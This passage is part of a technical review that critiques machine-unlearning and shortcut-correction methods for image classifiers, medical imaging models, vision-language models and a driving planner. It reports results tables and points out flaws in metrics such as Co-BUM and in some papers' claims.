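where **w** is the list of all the weights for that class. This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For example, if a class has the two weights 2 and 1, editing the first gives −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1. A full edit usually does too much damage, so the method blends the old and new values. A 10% edit would change the 2 to 1.7.

The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Hakemi and colleagues report. In MetaShift, the training pictures show dogs with benches and bikes, and cats with sofas and beds. The test pictures show both animals with shelves.

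| Method | Group labels required | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| DFR | validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Single-weight edit | none, by the paper's count | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

Editing one weight has a remarkably large effect, but the "none" in the last row understates the labels required. To decide how far to edit, the developer tracks average and worst-group accuracy and stops when a different group becomes the worst, which requires group labels. The new last layer also requires labelled examples of the spurious attribute. For CelebA, the researchers used gender labels for all 202,599 pictures.

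### Distant birds, a red patch and smiling faces

Aylapuram and colleagues argue for unlearning by citing medicine and driving, but their experiments were on three datasets of ordinary photographs, with no medical scans or road scenes. They used ResNet-18, a small standard network.

The first experiment used CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. Some species appear mostly at a distance, so a bird's apparent size is a clue to its species. The forget set was the one-third of pictures in which the bird takes up the least space. The second was the red-patch experiment on CIFAR-10, with the patched birds as the forget set. The third used CelebA to classify faces as smiling or not, with gender as the spurious attribute, because about 60,000 of the smiling faces were women's and only about 10,000 were men's. The description of this experiment doesn't define the forget set.

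In the table below, "parity gap cut" and "odds gap cut" are the percentages by which each method reduced the original model's violations of demographic parity and equalized odds. A negative number means the violation grew. Co-BUM is the study's combined score.

| Data and method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Parity gap cut | Odds gap cut | Seconds | Co-BUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
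| Birds: original model | 80.67% | 81.33% | 78.69% | – | – | 519 | – |
| Birds: retraining | 17.67% | 72.33% | 63.03% | 94.51% | 51.74% | 222 | – |
| Birds: gradient ascent | 37.00% | 74.67% | 64.41% | 93.75% | 41.76% | 299 | 0.71 |
| Birds: LoRA | 77.83% | 80.33% | 57.47% | 88.53% | −11.14% | 233 | 0.11 |
| Birds: SCRUB | 67.67% | 79.17% | 45.72% | 91.92% | 8.53% | 237 | 0.38 |
| Birds: FMD | 66.83% | 69.83% | 65.13% | 94.86% | 46.61% | 249 | 0.52 |
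| Patch: original model | 99.80% | 87.40% | 85.50% | – | – | 552 | – |
| Patch: retraining | 14.10% | 83.10% | 75.70% | 83.28% | 83.28% | 210 | – |
| Patch: gradient ascent | 45.30% | 85.80% | 78.30% | −9.46% | −9.46% | 266 | 0.39 |
| Patch: LoRA | 48.70% | 84.80% | 79.00% | 30.28% | 30.28% | 198 | 0.50 |
| Patch: SCRUB | 45.30% | 86.30% | 84.70% | 22.08% | 22.08% | 323 | 0.46 |
| Patch: FMD | 74.70% | 85.80% | 80.40% | −34.70% | −34.70% | 296 | 0.38 |
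| Faces: original model | 95.95% | 96.13% | 94.20% | – | – | 1,582 | – |
| Faces: retraining | 87.27% | 95.56% | 92.33% | −29.62% | 1.50% | 1,310 | – |
| Faces: gradient ascent | 3.39% | 58.31% | 50.90% | 97.37% | 98.13% | 80 | 0.77 |
| Faces: LoRA | 70.52% | 87.81% | 88.25% | −11.84% | 18.77% | 1,024 | 0.54 |
| Faces: SCRUB | 79.24% | 93.89% | 91.01% | 57.60% | −71.05% | 741 | 0.42 |

The abstract reports parity improvements of up to 94.86% on the bird dataset, 30.28% on CIFAR-10 and 97.37% on the face dataset, "with minimal accuracy loss". Each figure comes from a different method (FMD, LoRA and gradient ascent).

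Gradient ascent produced the largest reduction, cutting the parity gap on faces by 97.37%, but the result is worthless because test accuracy fell from 94.20% to 50.90% on a question with two possible answers. A model that gives everybody the same answer satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because its rates can't differ between men and women, and the gradient-ascent model looks very much like that. Aylapuram and colleagues acknowledge a steep decline in performance, but they also present a heat map of one woman's face as evidence that this model had learned to look at facial structure. They reason that it alone correctly answered "not smiling", but a model that gives that answer for nearly everyone would also get that picture right.

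None of the other methods corrected the bias on the face images either. SCRUB kept most of the accuracy and more than halved the parity gap, but it widened the equalized-odds gap by 71%. LoRA narrowed the equalized-odds gap and widened the parity gap, both by smaller amounts, and lost six points of test accuracy. The paper notes this divergence and warns that gains in parity may be superficial. The table supports that warning, but the abstract reports only parity.

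Retraining without the forget set made parity on faces 29.62% worse. The other methods are supposed to approximate this retraining, so a perfect approximation would also have made parity worse. Deleting a block of examples changes the balance between groups, but the change is not guaranteed to improve parity.

On the bird images, every method cut the parity gap by about 90%, but test accuracy fell by 13.6 to 33 percentage points, which is not a minimal loss. The study also counts low accuracy on the forget set as a success. That set consists of distant birds, and the retrained model recognised fewer than one in five of them. Anyone who wants a model to stop using distance as a cue presumably wants it to recognise birds at any distance. By this measure, a driving model could pass by failing to recognise distant pedestrians.

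The red patch should have been easy to unlearn, because it is bright, sits in one corner and appears only on birds. Among the methods that need less compute than retraining, LoRA did best on fairness, though SCRUB came close and kept nearly six points more test accuracy. The two fairness columns are identical in every row for this dataset, so they count as one measurement. Forget accuracy is again a poor guide, because a model that ignored the patch would recognise patched birds about as often as plain ones, but the retrained model recognised only 14% of patched birds.

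FMD made the patch bias 34.7% worse. Aylapuram and colleagues had built counterfactual images by covering the patch, and they suggest that its absence then became a cue. Avoiding this requires symmetrical changes, such as adding patches to cats and aeroplanes as well as removing them from birds. The result is weak evidence about FMD as Chen and colleagues designed it, because the version tested used ordinary fine-tuning on the covered images instead of the single influence-based step. Aylapuram and colleagues also left FMD out of the face experiment because they lacked counterfactuals, although Chen and colleagues had run it on CelebA with matched photographs.

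Approximate unlearning did not consistently save time over retraining in these experiments, though saving time is the usual argument for it. On the birds, retraining took 222 seconds and every other method took longer. With the patch, only LoRA was faster, by 12 seconds. On the faces, all three were faster than retraining, but SCRUB's 741 seconds can't include the 1,310 needed to train its teacher. The results might differ for larger models, since retraining them takes far longer, but these experiments don't show that. The table also gives only one figure per method and doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

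### A combined score that favours speed

Co-BUM, the Concerted Bias and Unlearning Metric, combines five components: utility *U*, fairness *F*, forgetting quality *Q*, privacy *P* and efficiency *E*. It is a weighted harmonic mean:

Co-BUM = (α_U + α_F + α_Q + α_P + α_E) / (α_U/U + α_F/F + α_Q/Q + α_P/P + α_E/E)

Utility compares the model's retain and test accuracy with those of the retrained model. Privacy depends on how well an attacker can tell whether a picture was in the training data. Efficiency is the logarithm of the retraining time divided by the logarithm of the unlearning time. Forgetting, privacy and efficiency each have a weight of 1, while utility and fairness each have 0.25. Utility and fairness, which matter most to a patient or a pedestrian, therefore make up one seventh of the total weight.

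The effect is easy to calculate for gradient ascent on the faces. Its utility is the average of 58.31/95.56 and 50.90/92.33, or about 0.58. If the other four components were all perfect, its score would be

3.5 / (0.25/0.58 + 3.25) ≈ 0.95

A model that guesses could therefore score 0.95 out of 1. With equal weights, it would score 0.87, which is still too high. The model actually scored 0.77, the highest of the eleven in the study, but it can barely distinguish smiling faces from unsmiling ones.

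The abstract also reports an average score of 0.62 across the three settings, without naming a method. Only gradient ascent matches that figure; LoRA averages 0.38 and SCRUB 0.42. The printed formula defines *Q* as 1 minus the ratio of the model's forget accuracy to the retrained model's, which makes *Q* negative for every method on the birds and the patch. A harmonic mean makes no sense with negative components, so those scores must depend on some additional rule.

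For a privacy request, the weights may be defensible, because the developer must delete the data and may have to do so often. A hospital correcting a diagnostic model has little reason to care whether the correction took four minutes or five. It needs the model to find disease in every group of patients, and neither speed nor privacy can make up for failing at that. A model should have to reach a required level of accuracy in its worst group before anyone compares it on other grounds.

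### When unlearning removes the wrong thing

A fall in forget accuracy can be misleading about what the model has lost. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a different task, in which a model had to forget a whole class, such as waterbirds, after training on data in which 99.5% of the images were aligned.

Kwon and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the class and tracked the aligned and conflicting images separately. The model forgot the conflicting images much more readily than the aligned ones, such as waterbirds on water. But the loss on the conflicting images also dropped sharply during unlearning, and the model became better at recognising some of the birds it was meant to forget. They suspected that the update was erasing the link to the background instead of the concept of a waterbird. To test this, they froze the network's internal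 features and trained a simple classifier to predict the background from them. The classifier did significantly worse after unlearning than before. They use the term *shortcut unlearning* for erasing the background link instead of the class.

On a test set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, the gradient-ascent model still recognised 23.5% of the forgotten birds. That average hides a gap of 43.4 percentage points. By the paper's figures, the model recognised 45.2% of the birds in one background group, presumably the aligned one, and only 1.8% in the other. (The paper calls the 45.2% "worst-group accuracy", because there the worst group is the one that the model still recognises best.)

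Kwon and colleagues propose CUPID, which tries to separate the two kinds of knowledge without group labels. For each image in the forget set, it changes the parameters slightly and measures how much the loss rises. The rise tends to be sharper for conflicting images, so CUPID treats the 5% with the sharpest rise as a rough sample of images that the model classifies by the bird itself. It uses this sample to find the weights that matter most for recognising the bird, and directs the forgetting at those weights. On the same test set, the resulting model recognised 6.0% of the forgotten birds, with a gap of 12.0 points. On BAR, an image dataset in which human actions correlate with particular places, the model still recognised 3.8% of the forgotten class, compared with about 30% for the next best method. Its accuracy on the other classes fell to 88.2%, whereas retraining gave 93.8%.

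The update that accidentally debiased the model also destroyed much of its ability to recognise the class, and the developer did not control the balance between the two effects. If a forget set consists of aligned images, as with the patched birds, the images contain both the cue and the real object, and gradient ascent can lower accuracy on them by erasing either. Kwon and colleagues' check on the background is therefore more informative than forget accuracy, though it shows only what the model encodes, not what it uses.

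### Where the errors go

In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to other groups when a model forgets one. They used CLIP, which places images and sentences in the same mathematical space and can label a picture with the closest sentence. The sentences described a young woman, a young man, an old woman and an old man, and the pictures were 19,962 faces from CelebA. The group to be forgotten was young women, who made up just over half of the faces.

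The simplest of the three methods replaced the text vector for "young woman" with zeros, so that CLIP could never assign that label. In the smallest model, accuracy on young women fell from 98.8% to zero, as intended. Accuracy on old women rose by 71.2 percentage points, while accuracy on young men and old men changed by less than one. The model now labelled most young women as old women. In CLIP's space, the average picture of a young woman is closer to that of an old woman (a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means the same direction) than to that of a young man (0.885). Two larger versions of CLIP behaved the same way.

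The title's question is whether forgetting one group harms another, and for this method the answer is stranger than the paper suggests. No remaining group lost accuracy, as one would expect, since removing a wrong answer can't make the model less likely to choose the right one. The paper's figures imply that CLIP recognised only about 26% of old women before unlearning, mostly because it took the rest for young women, and 97% afterwards. The harm was to the reliability of the label "old woman". If nearly all of the 10,331 young women are now called old, only about 15% of the people given that label are old women. Accuracy by group doesn't reveal this because it doesn't measure how often a label is right when the model uses it.

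The other two methods did reduce accuracy for people outside the forgotten group. Prompt reweighting, which shifts the remaining text vectors towards the deleted one, lowered accuracy on young men by 14 to 26 points. The refusal vector method removes a direction from the image features and is related to the concept directions that researchers have tried on medical models. With this method, the smallest model still recognised 64% of young women, and accuracy fell by 30 points on young men and 34 points on old men.

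Haruna and colleagues summarise such shifts in a redistribution score, the average size of the change in accuracy over the remaining groups. The separate figures are much more useful, because the score counts the harmless-looking 71-point gain the same as a 71-point loss. None of the methods used gradient-based training, and the researchers leave open whether SCRUB and similar methods shift errors in the same way. Their experiment also removes an answer rather than a shortcut. Still, a developer who corrects a chest X-ray model should expect some patients to be misclassified under the most similar remaining diagnosis, and should count them there.

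### Separating the object from its background

The 2026 paper *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* comes closer to targeting the shortcut itself. Its framework, PURGE, deals with models that may answer yes to questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" because the image contains water.

PURGE has two variants besides the one that cuts objects out of their backgrounds. PURGE-H sorts examples by whether the model answered correctly and puts its mistakes in the forget set. PURGE-M uses a language model to suggest cues that often accompany an object and an object detector to find them in the images. Images with the object but not the cue go in the retain set, and images with the cue but not the object go in the forget set. This automates part of the search for spurious cues, at least for cues that have a name. A language model asked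 what is often found near a collapsed lung would not list the faint texture of a particular scanner's images.

The researchers tried three losses with each variant, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) usually worked best. Its penalty on the forget set is

(2λ/β) × average of log[1 + (P_new / P_old)^β]

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the updated and original models give to the answer to be forgotten, λ is the strength of forgetting and β controls how sharply the penalty responds. As P_new approaches zero, so does the penalty. Unlike gradient ascent, the method therefore has a natural place to stop.

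A direct test for the shortcut used pictures that kept an object's usual surroundings but not the object itself. The original model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases, and the corrected versions in 12% to 23%. On POPE, a separate test of whether objects are present, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.6-7B detected rose from 54.5% to 96.2% with PURGE-M and NPO. Simply answering "no" more often, which could also reduce false reports, would have lowered that share.

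The researchers also counted new mistakes, which few of these studies do. On 2,400 questions about spurious cues, correcting the LLaVA model fixed 464 wrong answers and introduced 18 new errors. The new errors mostly involved small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, which the surroundings had presumably helped the model identify. Eighteen new errors is reassuring for a chatbot, but small and half-hidden objects are also what a driving model most needs to detect. These figures warrant caution because the paper gives the same model's accuracy on this benchmark as 78.3% in one place and 71.9% in another.

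The results on Waterbirds are more modest. A version of CLIP started with a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds raised this to 77.1%, and the best version of PURGE reached 79.6%, so fine-tuning alone achieved most of the gain. PURGE had a larger advantage in average accuracy, which it kept at 90.9%, whereas fine-tuning lowered it to 81.3%. The variant that cuts out objects scored 75.1% in the worst group, below plain fine-tuning. GroupDRO scored 73.7% in this comparison, far below the 91.4% that Hakemi and colleagues report for it on the same dataset. The underlying networks differ, so figures from separate papers are not a sound basis for ranking methods.

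### What a planted shortcut can prove

When researchers plant a shortcut themselves, they know every image that contains it and can add or remove it, so they can test a correction directly. For example, they could put the red patch on 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes and count how many the corrected model calls birds. If the number is no higher than without the patch, the correction has worked for that patch in those pictures. Aylapuram and colleagues planted the patch but did not report such a count, and relied on group gaps and heat maps instead.

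Planted shortcuts are also good at exposing failures. If a method can't remove a red square in a known position when every affected image is labelled, a hospital has no reason to trust it with an unknown cue. Success on a planted shortcut is much weaker evidence that a method will work on an unknown one, partly because most of these methods used information that a hospital would first have to find. This information identified the affected images, the background, or the group that was doing worst when it was time to stop editing.

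Planted cues are also easy to separate from the evidence. Removing the background from a photo of a bird leaves every feature that defines the species. Hakemi and colleagues found a harder case when they trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, then tried to remove single digits from it. The edit worked for every digit except 3, and they attribute the failure to features that a 3 shares with an 8. Medical cues often overlap with the evidence too. An enlarged heart and the pacemaker that accompanies it occupy the same part of an X-ray, so a correction that weakens the model's use of the pacemaker may also weaken its use of the heart. Experiments on birds or celebrity faces cannot measure how much diagnostic evidence would be lost with the cue.

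## Correction experiments on medical and driving models

A group based mainly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin has tested corrections on images of skin lesions and X-rays of hands. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced the group's basic approach, class artifact compensation (ClArC). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

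### Finding the direction of a cue

Each layer of a network turns an image *x* into a list of numbers **a**(*x*), called the layer's activations. ClArC assumes that adding a cue to an image, such as a plaster beside a mole, always shifts the activations in roughly the same direction. The developer estimates this direction, called a *concept activation vector*, from images labelled as with or without the cue. Nobody has to outline the cue, so the method can also handle cues that cover the whole image, such as a shift in colour.

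The usual estimate of the cue's direction is the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate images with the cue from images without it. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) reports that this estimate is often wrong. In an invented example that shows why, a model has two activations, *t* + *n* and *n*, where *t* is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and *n* is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves only *t*, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding the cue changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees away.

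Dreyer and colleagues instead used the covariance between the activations and the label:

**h** = Σ (**a**(*x*) − **ā**)(*t* − *t̄*)

where **ā** and *t̄* are averages. In the example, this gives a multiple of (1, 0), because *n* does not vary with the cue. To test the estimates on real networks, they added planted cues to images and measured how the activations changed. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' directions.

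The estimated direction is less accurate without matched images. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the direction for light reflections on skin photographs. The average similarity with the true change was 0.62 using pairs of images that differed only in a pasted reflection, but 0.47 using ordinary photographs with and without reflections, which are what a hospital would have.

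### Projecting the direction out, or penalising it

*Projective ClArC* changes the activations while the model runs:

**a**′ = **a** − **v**(**v** · (**a** − **z**))

Here **v** is the cue's direction, scaled to length one, and **z** is the average activation for images without the cue. The correction sets every image's value along **v** to the average for images without the cue. It requires no retraining, but if real signs of disease also vary along **v**, the model loses that information too. *Augmentive ClArC* instead adds the cue's direction to the activations of all classes during further training, so that the cue no longer distinguishes between classes.

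Dreyer and colleagues proposed a third version, RR-ClArC (the letters stand for "right reason"), which penalises the model's sensitivity to the cue during fine-tuning. Its extra loss is

(∇f(**a**) · **h**)²

where f is the part of the network that turns the activations into an answer. In the simple model from the discussion of race, with score = w₁*z*₁ + w₂*z*₂ and the cue in *z*₂, this penalty is just w₂². Training therefore shrinks the weight on the cue but leaves the cue encoded in the model. The layers that produce the activations have to stay frozen, because otherwise the direction would move. For VGG-16, the penalty made fine-tuning about 20% slower.

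The researchers planted both medical cues in this study. In the first task, where the model estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, they brightened some X-rays from one age group. In the second, they hid a message in images of one class of skin lesion by changing the least significant bits of the pixels, which people can barely see. Each cell below gives the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy on test images that all carry the planted cue.

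| Task and network | No correction | Projection | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, VGG-16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Hand X-rays, ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| Hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |
| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
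| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

In all three networks, RR-ClArC recovered much of the accuracy lost to the planted cue. Projection worked well on hand X-rays in two networks, but on skin lesions it cut EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Testing projection only on VGG-16 would not have revealed this failure.

Dreyer and colleagues describe the effect of RR-ClArC on clean images as insignificant, which understates the loss on skin lesions. There, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell by 5.5 points on clean images and rose by 12.7 on images with the cue. The correction therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of patients' images carry the cue. For a rarer cue, it would lower overall accuracy but might still be justified if the errors it prevents are more serious than those it causes, such as missed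 melanomas.

A developer can apply the penalty to one answer at a time. To test this, the researchers added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Correcting only the "tench" answer preserved accuracy on classes such as digital clocks, for which similar features are real evidence, while both older versions of ClArC reduced it. A chest X-ray model that reports several findings might need the same treatment, since a drain is a spurious cue for a collapsed lung but essential evidence for judging whether the drain is in the right place.

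### Plasters, rulers and the letter L

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, looked for cues that nobody had planted. On the hand X-rays, they found that a model was using the letter "L", a lead marker that shows which hand is in the picture. All hands in the collection are scaled to a similar size, so the marker looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and its size indicates the child's age. They found this cue by examining the image regions that most strongly activated individual features. Their other search method, which groups similar heat maps, did not reveal it.

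The skin lesion models relied on plasters, rulers and ink. Plasters are a particular concern because, as Bareeva and colleagues note, they appeared only beside benign lesions in the training data, so a plaster made models less likely to predict melanoma. To test corrections, Pahde and colleagues cut plasters out of real photographs and pasted them onto other test images. Their positions were therefore artificial, and some plasters may have covered part of the lesion.

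The most consistent method in these tests was RRR ("right for the right reasons"), an older method that penalises the model for responding to pixels inside an outline of the cue. In VGG-16, it raised accuracy on images with pasted plasters from 71.5% to 74.4% and lowered accuracy on the original images from 80.1% to 78.0%. The share of heat-map relevance on the plaster fell from 45.5% to 14.3%, while accuracy on the plaster images rose by only about three points, so a heat map can make a correction look much more successful than it is. Projection and augmentation barely changed the heat maps but improved accuracy by 1.5 and 1.6 points.

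RRR depends on the outline of the cue. When Dreyer and colleagues tried it with VGG-16 on the brightened hand X-rays, where the cue covers the whole image, accuracy on images with the cue stayed at 49.8%.

Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG-16 for ink, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping each earlier penalty in place so that the model would not relearn the cue. After three rounds, accuracy on images with pasted cues rose by 0.6 points for ink, 3.0 for plasters and 3.1 for rulers, while accuracy on the original images fell by 0.2 points. Several real cues can therefore be corrected in one model with little loss of accuracy, but the gains were small. All these tests used networks published between 2014 and 2019, so they don't show how well the methods work on the much larger models that hospitals may use now.

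### Correcting only when the cue is present

Most of the damage from projection is to images that needed no correction. Bareeva and colleagues found that pale skin and white patches activate the direction for light reflections, and these features may matter to a diagnosis. They therefore proposed *reactive* correction, which runs the model once and then applies the projection only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the model has predicted a class associated with the cue, that a separate detector has found the cue, or both. The model needs no retraining, though somebody has to build the detector if one is used.

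They tested the method on images of skin lesions with real plasters, ink and reflections, and on a second test set where they had pasted a reflection onto every image. "Reactive" in the table means that both conditions had to hold.

| Network and correction | Images without cues | Images with real cues | Images with a planted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 79.5% | 78.6% | 20.1% |
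| VGG-16, projection | 63.8% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| VGG-16, reactive | 79.2% | 83.9% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-18, none | 83.3% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18, projection | 61.0% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-18, reactive | 83.0% | 80.4% | 50.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 85.3% | 83.9% | 57.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, projection | 51.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reactive | 84.4% | 58.9% | 63.0% |

On images without cues, reactive correction avoided nearly all the damage that projection caused. Projection left EfficientNet-B0 with an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 score of 8.5% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the diagnoses). A model that gave every image the most common of eight diagnoses would get the same scores.

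The results on images with real cues are less encouraging. In EfficientNet-B0, reactive correction reduced accuracy on these images from 83.9% to 58.9%, a loss that the paper's discussion does not address. Part of the loss may be an expected result of removing the shortcut, since most images with plasters are aligned cases, in which the shortcut gives the right answer. Even so, the correction would make a wrong diagnosis more likely for a patient with a plaster. The accuracies reported for these images are all consistent with a group of 56, so the small differences for the other two networks may mean little, but 14 extra errors out of 56 would be hard to attribute to chance.

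Reactive correction also helps only when its condition triggers. When every image had a planted reflection, ResNet-18 gained 0.2 points with the version that required both conditions and 9.4 with the version that checked only the predicted class. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should. Requiring more evidence before correcting protects patients whose images lack the cue, but leaves more images that contain it uncorrected.

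### Corrections during training, and at other hospitals

Scanner signatures are harder to remove than plasters because they affect every pixel. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete tackled them in *Deep Learning-Based Unlearning of Dataset Bias for MRI Harmonisation and Confound Removal* (2021). Their networks learn a task from brain scans, such as predicting a person's age, while a second component learns to identify the scanner from the same internal features. A further step then changes the features to confuse that component. If it gives scanner *k* out of *N* the probability *p*ₖ, the step minimises

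−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ₖ

which is lowest when every scanner seems equally likely. The method is called unlearning, but it removes information about scanners rather than the influence of particular scans, and it requires further training with a scanner label for each image. If one hospital's scanner sees sicker patients, removing every trace of the scanner may also remove some signs of disease.

*Erase to Enhance* (2024), by Xue, Liu and colleagues, is closer to machine unlearning in the original sense. When a network that reconstructs MRI images from incomplete measurements was trained on scans of different organs, it could add structures that were not there. The researchers reduced this by making the network unlearn one organ's data, without retraining it from scratch.

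Two other methods require another round of training. The developers of RoentMod, the tool that edits diseases into chest X-rays, added its edited images to the training data, and their models then relied less on unrelated diseases. Müller and Berens tested feature disentanglement, which trains a network to separate information about the disease from information about the spurious attribute.

Retraining does not guarantee success either. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined seven visual artefacts in skin-lesion images. They applied a leading method at the time for preventing models from learning spurious correlations, and concluded that such methods were not ready to solve the problem for skin lesions.

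A correction can also work at one hospital and fail at the next. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six collections of chest X-rays from around the world and on images of skin and eyes. Correcting demographic shortcuts closed fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models that best balanced performance and fairness there often did not do so on data from elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't rely on fairness results from the developer's own data. The models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be the fairest in new places. This gives some reason to care about what a model encodes as well as what it uses, because a cue that barely affects its answers at one hospital may affect them more at another.

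### Masking irrelevant objects in a driving planner

There is much less evidence of this kind for driving models. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to correct a trained planner. Its method looks for objects that influence the planned path but could not physically affect the car, then hides them from the planner while it runs, without changing the planner's weights.

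Many planners represent each detected object as a separate list of numbers, called a *query*. CADET removes one query at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. It divides this by the largest movement that any object causes in the same frame, which gives an influence *I* between 0 and 1. It then estimates whether the object could matter:

ρ = *c* × max(π, τ) × ω

Here *c* is the detector's confidence in the object, and π is how far the object overlaps with the car's likely path, allowing for its movement. The urgency τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight that is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The final score is

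*I* × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

where σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as rain and night, and λ sets how much that counts. If ρ is at least 0.6, CADET protects the object by setting the score to zero. Otherwise, it masks the object if the score is above 0.5.

The physical estimate is needed because statistics alone can't show whether an object is a real reason to brake. If drivers in the recordings always happened to brake near postboxes, a postbox would influence the planner as consistently as a pedestrian. The physical estimate uses geometry, which doesn't depend on how often postboxes and braking occurred together.

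Real recordings have no labels for spurious influence, so Guo and colleagues built a test with 400 simple artificial scenes. They wrote a mock planner that braked for real hazards and gave it two shortcuts, braking for postboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunny weather. *Precision* is the share of flagged objects that were spurious influences, and *recall* is the share of spurious influences that were flagged. *F1* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

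| How objects are flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large influence on the plan | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physically irrelevant | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

These figures mean that CADET found about 236 of the roughly 265 spurious influences among 1,790 objects, and wrongly flagged about 12 other objects. Flagging by influence alone found slightly more but wrongly flagged over 470 objects, including many real hazards.

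The test suits CADET, however. The real hazards in the test are vehicles and pedestrians in or entering the car's path, and the spurious objects are static and mostly beside the road. ρ separates objects in nearly the same way. The F1 of 0.92 therefore shows that the method works when that distinction is correct, but it does not estimate accuracy on real streets. In other versions of the mock planner, F1 ranged from 0.61, where the shortcuts were weak, to 0.96.

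Guo and colleagues tested stability by inserting a new irrelevant object into the scene and measuring how much the plan moved. They did not simply delete the irrelevant objects and check that the plan stayed the same, because a method that had already masked every object with a low ρ would have nothing left to delete and would get a perfect score even if ρ were wrong. On their measure, where 1 means no movement, masking raised the mock planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Hiding everything with a low ρ scored 0.99 but removed 67% of the objects in the scene, compared with 13% for CADET. A stability score is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of the scene that the correction has hidden.

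Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, a relevant road user moved the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly responded to the right things. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one, which they treat as evidence of occasional severe reliance on irrelevant objects. But this compares a maximum with an average. Frames averaged around 40 irrelevant objects and fewer than one relevant one, so the largest of the 40 effects would look large even if the planner's small responses to irrelevant objects were mostly noise.

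Masking the flagged objects, an average of 1.63 per frame, changed SparseDrive's results very little. Distance error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance error can't detect a change in what the planner relies on. That fits the earlier evidence about ego status, but the result would look the same if masking had done nothing useful or had made the planner slightly worse. Their stability measure rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and for real images they had to use the flawed version, which exaggerates the improvement. Closed-loop driving with and without the masks would be a much better test, which they leave to future work.

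### How masking could hide a real hazard

According to the paper, masking cannot remove a true cause because the method protects every physically plausible object. This holds only if ρ is correct, and ρ comes from the detector's own output. These invented cases apply the formula with the paper's thresholds but omit the term for varying conditions.

| Invented object | Confidence | Path or collision relevance | Class weight | ρ | Influence | Result |
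|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | protected |
| Postbox beside the road | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.84 | masked, score 0.81 |
| Pedestrian in the road, clearly detected | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | protected |
| The same pedestrian, poorly lit | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.90 | masked, score 0.58 |

In the last row, the planner would have responded correctly to a pedestrian detected with low confidence, but the correction would have prevented that response. The formula gives low-confidence objects a lower plausibility, but uncertainty about a pedestrian in the road should be a reason for caution. The correction therefore makes the detector's errors more dangerous. If the detector misses the pedestrian completely, CADET can't help either, because there is no query to protect.

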